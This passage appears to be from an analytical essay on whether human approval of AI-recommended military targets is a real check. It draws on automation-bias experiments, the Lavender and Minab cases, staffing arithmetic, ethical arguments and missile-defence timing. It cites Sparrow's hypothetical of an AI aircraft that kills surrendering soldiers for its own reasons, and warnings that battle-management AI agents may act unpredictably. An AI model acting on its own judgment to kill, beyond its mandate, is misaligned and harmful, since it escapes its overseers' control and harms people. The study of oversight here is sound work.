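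*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most worrying results, from one experiment with 135 people at a university and another with 423 people online. In each round, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. When it introduced itself, the robot said it could make mistakes, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

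When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was random and so no evidence that they were right. A human-like appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65 per cent when the machine only displayed its disagreement in a text box.

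These participants' initial confidence averaged only about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. Anyone who assumed that the robot was better than a guess therefore had a reason to switch. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people who cannot check an answer themselves tend to adopt the machine's.

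*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was either an AI program or a human analyst. They changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's answer, so it is not directly comparable with the much higher rates Holbrook and colleagues found. Random advice matches about half the time, so people may have changed as many as 46 per cent of the answers it contradicted.

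People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since half of the advice was correct.

In 2025 the same two researchers and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, gave this test to 236 cadets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of the rounds with wrong AI advice, against 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for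 differences between the groups.

Those percentages understate how many errors would get past a reviewer, because they leave out participants who had already made the same mistake as the program and so had no answer to change. In the untimed practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If they did as well in the real rounds, cadets given wrong advice would have ended up with a wrong answer about 31 per cent of the time (23 plus 8), and the public 66 per cent (48 plus 18). By this rough estimate, the public would perform about as badly as the worse reviewer in the square. The cadets would do much better, but not as well as the reviewer who passes only 10 per cent of the errors.

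The comparison does not prove that military training made the difference, because the academy selects its students and the two surveys were three years apart. Cadets answering a questionnaire for a small course credit may also behave differently from officers in a war. The cadets may simply be more stubborn, since they changed their answers less often overall. But they switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that they paid attention to its reliability.

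More accurate software can make reviewers more likely to miss its errors. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update cuts the number of flagged civilians in the square from 49 to ten, and the reviewer, who now seldom sees an error, starts to approve 60 per cent of them instead of 10 per cent. The reviewer would then approve six civilians as targets, up from about five before the update.

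What people say about trusting machines may not match what they do. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in the military, compared a robot adviser with a human one on ethical decisions. Participants often doubted the robot's moral judgment, and none described following it blindly. But people who follow a machine too readily may not notice. Participants may also doubt a machine's morals more than its ability to recognise a target, which is what matters when someone approves a label.

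### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about hurried human approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to search large databases for suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

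The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also call the account of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". Drawing on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

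These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If commanders decided that a 10 per cent error rate was acceptable, a reviewer who approved targets quickly may have been following policy rather than showing automation bias. The army required an independent examination, but analysts under pressure may not have carried it out. Only records of how long reviewers took and how many targets they rejected could settle the matter, and the army has not published any.

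If the officers' account is right, the check added almost nothing, because it tested only whether each target was male. Suppose that Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 80 men and 20 women are not militants. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 980 targets, which raises the share of correct targets from 90 to about 92 per cent. The review would take about five and a half hours, and doubling that time would not improve the result unless the reviewers also checked whether each man was a militant.

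### The school in Minab

The role of Project Maven's software in the Iran war is better documented, at least in outline. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, reports 13,500 US strikes, almost all of them supported by Maven. Neither account includes how long anyone spent checking a target. Former officials quoted by O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, said the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

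On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. Two US officials told The Intercept that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the attack. The Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days later, according to the Associated Press (2026). A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

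The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its building lay inside the base's perimeter until a new wall separated the two some time between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Anyone who relied on a record from before the wall would have taken the building for part of a military base, but a recent satellite image or a web search could have raised doubts within minutes.

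Other claims come from unnamed officials. Two sources told Reuters that outdated targeting data may have been to blame. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Planners had also added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, which left much more material to review, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

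AI's role in the strike is the least certain point. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. It also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relays this report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which overstates it, since officials named AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published the review.

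Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If both are right, a human was in the loop and approved a mistaken recommendation. But Petraeus was stating a belief, and Bloomberg's report does not establish that Maven proposed the site first. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that the US command for the region would have had a longstanding list of potential targets in Iran. A person could have put the compound on that list by mistake years ago, and Maven could have repeated the error.

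If CNN's sources are right, automation bias is also only a partial explanation, because officials disregarded a correct warning from their software. The same platform may have recommended the site and marked the intelligence behind it as old. An official with too many targets to review could easily have accepted the recommendation and ignored the warning, because only acting on the warning would have added work.

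The strike is therefore strong evidence that an approval adds little when it relies on the same outdated record as the recommendation, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the error. To settle AI's role, the Pentagon would have to disclose who or what first listed the building, what the approving officer saw, and how much time the officer had to review it.

### Time for each target

A commander can work out in advance how many reviewers a targeting system needs. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and each should get ten minutes of review, the work will keep ten reviewers busy without a break. A single reviewer would have one minute for each target.

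Suppose the 60 proposals are as unreliable as the alarms in the square, so about 17 are fighters and 43 are civilians. Suppose also that reviewers approve 95 per cent of the fighters however much time they have, but approve 10 per cent of the civilians when they have ten minutes and 60 per cent when they have one.

| Staffing and method | Fighters approved | Civilians approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, ten minutes per target | 16 | 4 |
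| One reviewer, one minute per target | 16 | 26 |
| One reviewer, ten minutes each on six targets, rejecting the other 54 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| One reviewer, ten minutes each on six targets, approving the other 54 unseen | 17 | 39 |

A headquarters that counts only the fighters it hits would see almost no difference between ten reviewers and one. It would see the savings on staff long before it found out that 22 more civilians had been hit, and it might never find out.

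Careful review need not take many people. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 or more targets that US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war would have taken about 167 hours of work. Seven reviewers at any moment, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, could have done this in a day, and a military that can fly hundreds of missions a day can supply that many. The attackers could also have spread the work over the preceding weeks, because they could select many of the opening targets in advance.

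But ten minutes may not be enough to rebuild an old intelligence file. If an analyst needs four hours to collect new images, read the sources and confirm what a building is now used for, checking 1,000 targets in one day would take 500 people working eight-hour shifts. A team of 20, the size of the Maven cell in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, would have less than ten minutes per target working the same shifts. If software now does work that used to take analysts hours, as Erfan writes of Minab, the person approving the target may have no practical way to redo it.

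Ten reviewers who spend ten minutes on each proposal can also keep up with 60 an hour only if the proposals arrive at a steady pace. If 20 arrive at once, half wait ten minutes, and a moving target may be gone by then. Reviewers will be tempted to hurry when the battle is most confused, so a headquarters that wants ten minutes of review for urgent targets needs more than ten reviewers.

### What makes approval a real check

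Extra time helps only if the reviewer can use it to learn something new. The Kabul team had eight hours but spent them watching the same car through the same kind of camera. A reviewer needs evidence that the software did not use, such as a recent image in place of an old file, or an informant's report about the man in the video. This is probably the main reason the experiments' results differed. Participants who could compare an aircraft with a guide resisted most of the wrong advice, while those who had to rely on a fading memory of a picture usually followed it.

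Some researchers recommend having people decide before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to take time to think, or showing the recommendation only on request, and cite an experiment in which such methods reduced overtrust in advice about healthy meals. These methods may help, but Holbrook's participants chose an answer before seeing the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot's answer was different. Even when people decide first, they still need evidence that would let them defend their decision.

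Explanations from the software are not a reliable substitute for checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs push users to verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An explanation such as "flagged because of a rifle-shaped object" shows a reviewer where to look, but it also encourages them to see a rifle.

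Training should include practice with the machine's mistakes. An army could mix known false targets into the queue during exercises and count how many the reviewers approve. If a reviewer approves 30 out of 100, *m* is about 30 per cent, and the commander knows roughly how much the approval adds. Reviewers who regularly see planted errors would also have less reason to assume that a good system is always right. The exercise would have to use realistic files and time limits, since a reviewer who catches a planted error in a quiet classroom may miss a real one at the end of a night shift.

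Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. Holbrook's participants never did, and the planners of a strike may not either. After Minab, an officer from outside the regional command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, but the command has held on to it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that after grave harm to civilians, the Pentagon should have to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A pause could mean missing military opportunities, but without such a rule, reviewers may go on approving targets from the same faulty files.

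Some errors are easier to catch before a target reaches the final reviewer. DiNapoli objects that talk of "the loop" distracts from human work earlier in the process and encourages officials to add a person at the end. In Minab, someone could have corrected the record of the building at any time after the wall went up. The US command for the region has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could be good at this work because it can compare thousands of old files with recent images without tiring. But CNN's sources say officials ignored existing alerts, so a new alert will help only if it blocks the strike until someone has dealt with it.

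Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. An officer who must justify rejections but not approvals will learn to approve. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A reviewer who slows such an operation needs a commander who accepts the delay. Kahn and colleagues likewise point out that senior officers are at fault if the procedures they set require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

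A reviewer's freedom to refuse also depends on what happens to targets that nobody had time to examine. The lone reviewer who spends ten minutes on each target leaves 54 of the 60 unexamined. If the rules treat an unexamined target as rejected, about 15 fighters escape and 39 civilians live.

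## The argument for a human final decision

Careful approval costs staff, time and escaped fighters, so anyone who demands it for every attack needs a reason. The usual reason is that software cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones well enough. That argument has four premises:

1. The standard premise: an attack is permissible only if the attacker has distinguished the target as surely as the law requires.
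2. The software premise: current systems cannot do this for people, or for objects whose status depends on how the enemy uses them.
3. The operator premise: a person who decides at the moment of engagement can do it, or at least comes closer.
4. The planning premise: no earlier human decision about the area, the time and the type of target would do as well.

If all four hold for a given target, a person has to make the engagement decision. If any of them fails, this argument gives no reason to require that, although there may be other reasons.

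### The standard and the software

The standard premise is sound, but it does not settle who must distinguish soldiers from civilians, or when. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses that the law judges attacks, not weapons. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) go further, arguing that even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian can be lawful where there are no civilians. Their precedent is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing it at cities was unlawful. Firing it at troops in open desert could have been lawful, because whoever chose that target area would already have distinguished the troops from civilians.

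The premise about software's limits is well supported for now. Recognition software performs poorly on small objects and in unfamiliar conditions, and even a correct label often does not establish a person's legal status. But cautious firing rules could partly make up for poor recognition. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine software that scores the evidence for and against attacking each target. A small body suggests a child and lowers the score, while a person firing a weapon raises it. The software holds fire unless the score passes a threshold, which a commander could set higher in a quiet district than on an active front. Schmitt and Thurnher expect such software to be very hard to build.

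*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that when nobody wears a uniform, human soldiers often cannot tell fighters from civilians either and have to wait for a hostile act. A machine that also waits is not obviously worse, provided it recognises the act correctly.

### Whether a person does better

The operator premise contains two claims, that a person meets the standard and that a person comes closer to it than the software alone. Suppose a reasonable commander would want to be 90 per cent sure of a target before attacking, the software alone justifies 60 per cent confidence, and an operator's check raises this to 80. The operator has helped, but the attack is still impermissible because 80 per cent is below the standard.

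The duty of precaution is another reason to include a human check, even one that does not guarantee a lawful attack. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon on its own if an additional means of identification would measurably improve the result and is militarily feasible. They have in mind measures such as sending a reconnaissance drone ahead, but the reasoning seems to cover an operator as well, so an army would have to add a human check whenever it is feasible and useful.

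Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, recently defended the operator premise. He argues that software compares pixels with learned patterns and returns probabilities, while a soldier infers intentions from context and behaviour. A figure in a second-storey window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He rejects the view that more data and computing power will give software that judgement.

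Ramos's own order in August 2009 is an awkward example for his argument. After 20 hours of fighting, with air support overhead and every source in agreement, his platoon still wounded two of its own men. If judgment includes noticing when agreement is misleading, it failed that day. Ramos does not claim otherwise, and one order is little evidence of how often soldiers get such decisions right. The bigger weakness is that his slogan describes how a machine reaches an answer, while the operator premise concerns how often the answer is correct, and a machine that only computes could still be right more often than a tired lieutenant.

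People can also misidentify a target after a close look. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15 fighters made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* cites an investigation that found 130 human errors behind the incident. The article treats engagements like this one, with a moving and unidentified target, as beyond autonomous weapons "for now", so the case weakens the argument for trusting human judgement without supporting the use of machines instead.

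The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, makes the fullest case that machines could come to do better than soldiers. He gives six reasons:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure.
- It may have better sensors than a person.
- It has no fear or anger to cloud its decisions.
- It need not bend new information to fit what it already expects.
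- It can combine more sources in the time available.
- It could monitor the soldiers around it and report their violations.

Arkin also cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

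These figures are a good reason not to idealise human judgment, but they measure attitudes and misconduct, not mistaken identity. A robot without anger can still mistake a broom for a rifle. Arkin's first reason also supports remote control as much as autonomy, because a drone operator in another country has no need to shoot first in self-defence. Remote operators do have other weaknesses, and Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, list fatigue, emotional distress and overload, which slow reactions and cause errors.

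Arkin is convinced that robots can outperform soldiers ethically, but he says "daunting problems" remain, including how to tell combatants from noncombatants. His argument is therefore a forecast and gives a commander no reason to trust a particular weapon today.

Supporters of human control can point to the famous case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system reported an American missile launch. He was right that the alarm was false. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who call for a human in the loop picture someone like Petrov. But people remember Petrov because he was right, and an army cannot expect every operator to judge as well as he did. The case for relying on a human operator holds when the operator has time, independent evidence and freedom to refuse,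 but is weak otherwise.

### Deciding at launch

Schmitt and Thurnher direct their main argument at the planning premise. They see the commander's order to send the weapon into battle as the decisive moment. By then, people have already turned their judgments into settings, such as how much doubt to tolerate. The commander has to understand those settings, along with the weapon's range, sensors and blast radius, and decide whether it will behave lawfully in that place. If it will not, the commander breaks the law by sending it. They therefore find it somewhat misleading to say that a human is out of the loop.

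Two more recent policy works reach similar conclusions. Deveraux (2026), in a US military monograph, urges the Pentagon not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, and to define the judgment it expects throughout the engagement process. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommends that diplomats concentrate on reducing mistaken engagements instead of on human control as such. By that measure, the planning premise is a factual claim, because a late human decision is worth requiring if it prevents mistakes that earlier decisions let through.

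A decision made at launch often becomes outdated. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that the longer a weapon operates after anyone last adjusted it, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. For example, an army may have studied when farmers use a road, but the farmers may then change their habits.

A simple model shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an empty area at random, on average once every ten hours. If λ is the number of arrivals per hour and *t* the length of the search in hours, the probability that at least one vehicle arrives is

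1 − *e*^(−λ*t*).

The chance that a civilian vehicle enters the area is about 5 per cent during a half-hour search and 63 per cent during a ten-hour search. The weapon might recognise the vehicle as civilian, but the commander chose an empty area to avoid depending on that. The commander could therefore reasonably send the weapon there for half an hour but not for a day.

A late decision also matters when the facts that should decide a strike do not exist at launch. No planner can know that a soldier will raise his hands in 20 minutes, or that a family will stop beside a tank. An earlier decision can replace a later one only if the important facts are known at launch and are likely to stay true until impact. If the weapon will be out of radio contact after launch, the operator may have no later chance to decide.

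### Five targets

The premises give different answers for different targets.

| Target | Does a person need to decide at the moment of engagement? | Premise that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| An incoming missile | No | Software: the object's speed and path can identify it |
| A warship at sea | Not in waters known to be empty of other ships; otherwise usually yes | Planning: other ships may enter the search area |
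| Tanks in open desert | Not for a short attack in a checked area | Planning: the choice of area excludes civilians |
| A tank in a town | Yes | Planning: the people near it change |
| A person with a rifle | Yes, and the attack may still be impermissible | Software and planning require a person; the operator premise decides whether that is enough |

The premise that software cannot reliably tell military targets from civilian ones does not cover incoming missiles, which are military by nature. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that missile defences attack objects that can only be hostile. This is true of missiles, but radar detects a moving object, and software has to infer that it is a missile. Missile defence also often leaves too little time to ask a person for a decision.

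A warship is almost as distinctive, at least to a good camera. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, no civilian vessel could reasonably be mistaken for one. But a neutral country's frigate is also a warship, and a simple radar seeker may detect only a large metal object. Long range makes this worse. Saxon (2016), in *A human touch*, describes an American anti-ship missile that can fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. The United States classes the missile as semi-autonomous.

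Suppose such a missile flies 500 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour. A ship doing 30 knots can travel 31 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,000 square kilometres. If patrol aircraft have found no other ship in or near that circle, the commander's decision at launch is good enough. If a shipping lane crosses the circle, the commander is relying on the seeker to tell ships apart. Unless tests show that the seeker can do this, someone should check the target late in the flight.

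Schmitt and Thurnher give tanks in a remote desert as an example of a target that even an undiscriminating weapon may lawfully attack. They say the weapon's limited range or programming must keep it out of places where civilians live, and that it arguably needs a time limit too, since few areas stay empty forever. The commander must also know that no friendly tanks are there. Surrender is a serious problem only if the weapon circles long enough for crews to give up.

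In a town, the software may recognise the tank just as well, and the tank is just as lawful a target, but there are civilians nearby, so the standard premise has to cover proportionality as well as distinction. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest programming a maximum number of civilian deaths for each type of target. They think one civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting, and that the limit could rise if the weapon found a concentration of tanks or a tank heading for the front.

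Suppose a weapon is set to hold fire if it counts more than one civilian near its target. It would spare a tank beside a bakery with 12 people queuing outside, but would attack if those 12 were sheltering in the cellar, where it could not detect them. An operator could not see them either, but may know from a phone call that families on that street sleep in their cellars. The tank's military value also changes, since destroying it brings more advantage when it is shelling friendly troops than when it is parked far behind the front. Schmitt and Thurnher expect people to keep making the proportionality decision for the immediate future, but would let them make it when they launch the weapon or choose its settings. That seems adequate if the weapon strikes within a minute or two of someone surveying the street, but not if it searches for longer, unless it attacks only where the town is known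 to be empty.

The man with the rifle is the hardest case. His status can change within seconds, so neither planning nor a correct label can settle it. Human Rights Watch argues that machines could not read subtle cues in his behaviour or talk to him to defuse the situation. An operator watching through a drone's camera may not be able to talk to him either. If the operator sees only the video that the software has already analysed, approval may do nothing to make the attack permissible, and the right decision is to hold fire. A patrol on the ground, or an analyst who knows the man's history, may be able to do better.

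Some armed people are easier to classify. If uniformed soldiers hold a trench in an area that all civilians have left, the case is closer to that of the tanks in the desert. The remaining difficulty is recognising soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and how hard that is again depends largely on how long the weapon stays there.

Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would roughly match the distinction these cases suggest, but it would forbid the attack on the trench and allow the one on the tank in the town. Tanks also have people in them, so the accuracy argument supports the ban only as a useful rule of thumb. The title suggests a different reason for the ban, which is that targeting people this way dehumanises them.

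### The argument from dignity

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) explains that the Red Cross divides objections to autonomous weapons into those that depend on the limits of the technology and those that would hold however capable it became. All four premises belong to the first group. If software could recognise surrender and hidden civilians better than any operator, the accuracy argument would no longer hold.

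The dignity argument holds that a person killed by a machine is wronged even if he was a lawful target, because no one who understood death considered whether he should die. Asaro (2012), in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, argues that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that it is morally and legally legitimate "in each and every case". Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a related argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013: "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). He argued that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation, and also objected that machines "lack morality and mortality" (JURIST, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics*, 2013).

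One reply is that accepted weapons already kill people whom nobody has considered individually. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to convey respect for the enemy, or convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow, calls that difference illusory.

The comparison with artillery is a serious problem for Asaro's duty. If each death needs its own human determination, a great deal of ordinary warfare violates the duty. To avoid this, its defenders have to explain why sorting people by machine is worse than not sorting them at all. They may have an answer for some cases. The gunner has at least judged that everyone in the trench is part of a military position, but when a drone flying along a busy street kills one passer-by and spares the next according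 to a score, no person has judged either of them. The objection to leaving the decision to a machine is persuasive for the street but much weaker for the trench, and it doesn't apply to shooting down an incoming missile.

Another reply, from the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, is that an autonomous weapon does not really decide anything. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes the same view. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that such weapons deserve scrutiny even if they do not decide as people do, because they transform the role of the people who used to decide. This seems right, since an operator who would have looked at the man in the street no longer does, whatever we call the software's selection. But that does not establish that a person should look at him regardless of the consequences.

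Insisting on soldiers for the sake of dignity could lead to many more civilian deaths. If soldiers clearing a village would kill ten civilians by mistake and machines would kill four, choosing the soldiers means accepting six more deaths. Asaro's duty has no exception for such a case. A weaker view, that dignity should be the deciding factor only when the expected deaths are about equal, is easier to defend but would not support a complete ban.

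Heyns's demand for some deliberation also leaves open how much is enough and when it must happen. A commander who spends a day studying a barracks before sending an autonomous weapon has deliberated more than an operator who approves a name in 20 seconds. If respect requires deliberation, a hurried final approval is a poor way to provide it.

### The argument from responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that waging war justly requires someone to be answerable for each death. The victim's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has made no targeting error. It knows that they are surrendering and kills them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates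 for blame and rejects them all:

- The programmers may have warned buyers of the risk, and they cannot predict or control what a machine does once it has learned from experience.
- The commander sent the machine but did not control its choice. Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish someone for that.
- The machine cannot be punished, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are not mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

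Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use this comparison to argue against him. We readily blame the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, a militia that abducted and armed children, for the killings those children carried out. Someone who hands car keys to a learner and walks away is responsible for the crash. In the same way, a commander who deploys a machine that is not competent to choose its targets is responsible for the results. This is convincing if the commander could have known that the machine was not competent, but less so if the machine passed every test and then did something nobody had reason to expect.

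Simpson and Müller address that situation with an idea from engineering. Regulators decide what loads and floods a bridge must withstand, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers must obey the weight limit. If the bridge fails within those limits, at least one of these groups is responsible. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for an autonomous weapon among regulators, engineers and commanders in the same way, and accept that there may be some wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame.

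They allow this on two conditions. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare such a weapon to a dam that could burst but still makes drowning less likely for everyone in the valley.

The comparison with floods is too optimistic for war. An enemy, unlike a river, looks for weaknesses in software, so failures outside the tested limits may be common. The first condition also depends on how often an army fights. Even if machines lower the risk to civilians in each campaign, more civilians can die if machines also make campaigns more frequent, just as a lower error rate can still mean more wrong strikes. Heyns also worried that states might go to war more easily, in remarks that Lawfare reproduced.

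Sparrow's argument would still hold if weapons recognised targets perfectly, since the machine in his example recognises the surrender and bombs the column anyway. It would probably fail if their behaviour were perfectly predictable, because it would be fair to hold a commander who knew exactly what a weapon would do responsible for all of it. Sparrow says that existing autonomous weapons are like long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. That comparison still fits a drone that matches shapes to a list of targets, but it would fit less well if armies gave weapons to AI agents that set their own intermediate goals. Zampaglione and colleagues warn that such agents, when they help to manage a battle, may behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain.

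Criminal law has a narrower gap that could open sooner. A war crimes conviction requires proof of a guilty state of mind, and ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box* points out that a court might find that nobody had one if the weapon behaved unpredictably. States could reduce this gap without requiring a person to approve each target, either by making a named officer answerable for each launch or by compensating victims even when no crime is proved.

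Human approval would give investigators someone to question, but Sparrow expects it to avoid the problem only temporarily, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links will push armies to drop it. Until then, a pilot may still have to rely on software that marks each object on the screen as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, blaming the pilot may be as unfair as blaming the commander who launched the aircraft in Sparrow's example.

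Simpson and Müller's second condition gives a firmer reason to keep a person in the final decision. If a human check is feasible and would lower the risk to civilians, a weapon without one does not meet the condition, even if it is already safer than human soldiers.

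## Why some missile defences fire without a human decision

Some of the systems that defend ships, bases and tanks against incoming missiles and rockets fire without waiting for human approval. The usual justification is that a person would be too slow. This is true of only some missiles, and slowness alone would not make it acceptable to fire at something that nobody has checked.

### How much time a missile leaves

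A ship's radar cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. If the radar stands *h* metres above the sea and the missile flies *m* metres above it, the missile comes into view at a distance in kilometres of about

4.12 × (√*h* + √*m*).

A radar 20 metres up can therefore detect a missile skimming the waves at four metres when it is about 27 kilometres away. The crew cannot use the whole flight time from there, because the ship's own missile, the interceptor, has to fly too. Write *D* for the distance at which the radar detects the attacking missile, *d* for the distance at which the interceptor has to hit it, *v* for the attacker's speed and *u* for the interceptor's. The time left to decide is

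*w* = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *d* / *u*.

The table assumes an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second and has to hit its target at least five kilometres from the ship. For a second attempt, it also allows five seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time from the horizon to the ship | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
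| Time to decide, with one attempt | 68 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Time to decide, with room for a second attempt | 55 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Flight time over the last two kilometres | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

Bertuccelli estimated that a Patriot officer's check takes 10 to 60 seconds. A ship's crew uses different equipment, but if it needs about as long, it can usually decide in time whether to fire at the slower missile. Only a very quick crew could do so for the faster one, and the ship would then have only one attempt to shoot it down. To leave time for a second attempt, the ship has to fire almost as soon as its radar detects the missile.

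Guns such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980, cover the last two kilometres. The Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles, or 75 a second, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Over that distance it can fire about 500 rounds at the slower missile and about 170 at the faster one. If an operator hesitated for one second, the gun would lose nearly half of its shots at the faster missile. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of firing, so a gun that fires early at the wrong object may also run short of ammunition when a missile arrives.

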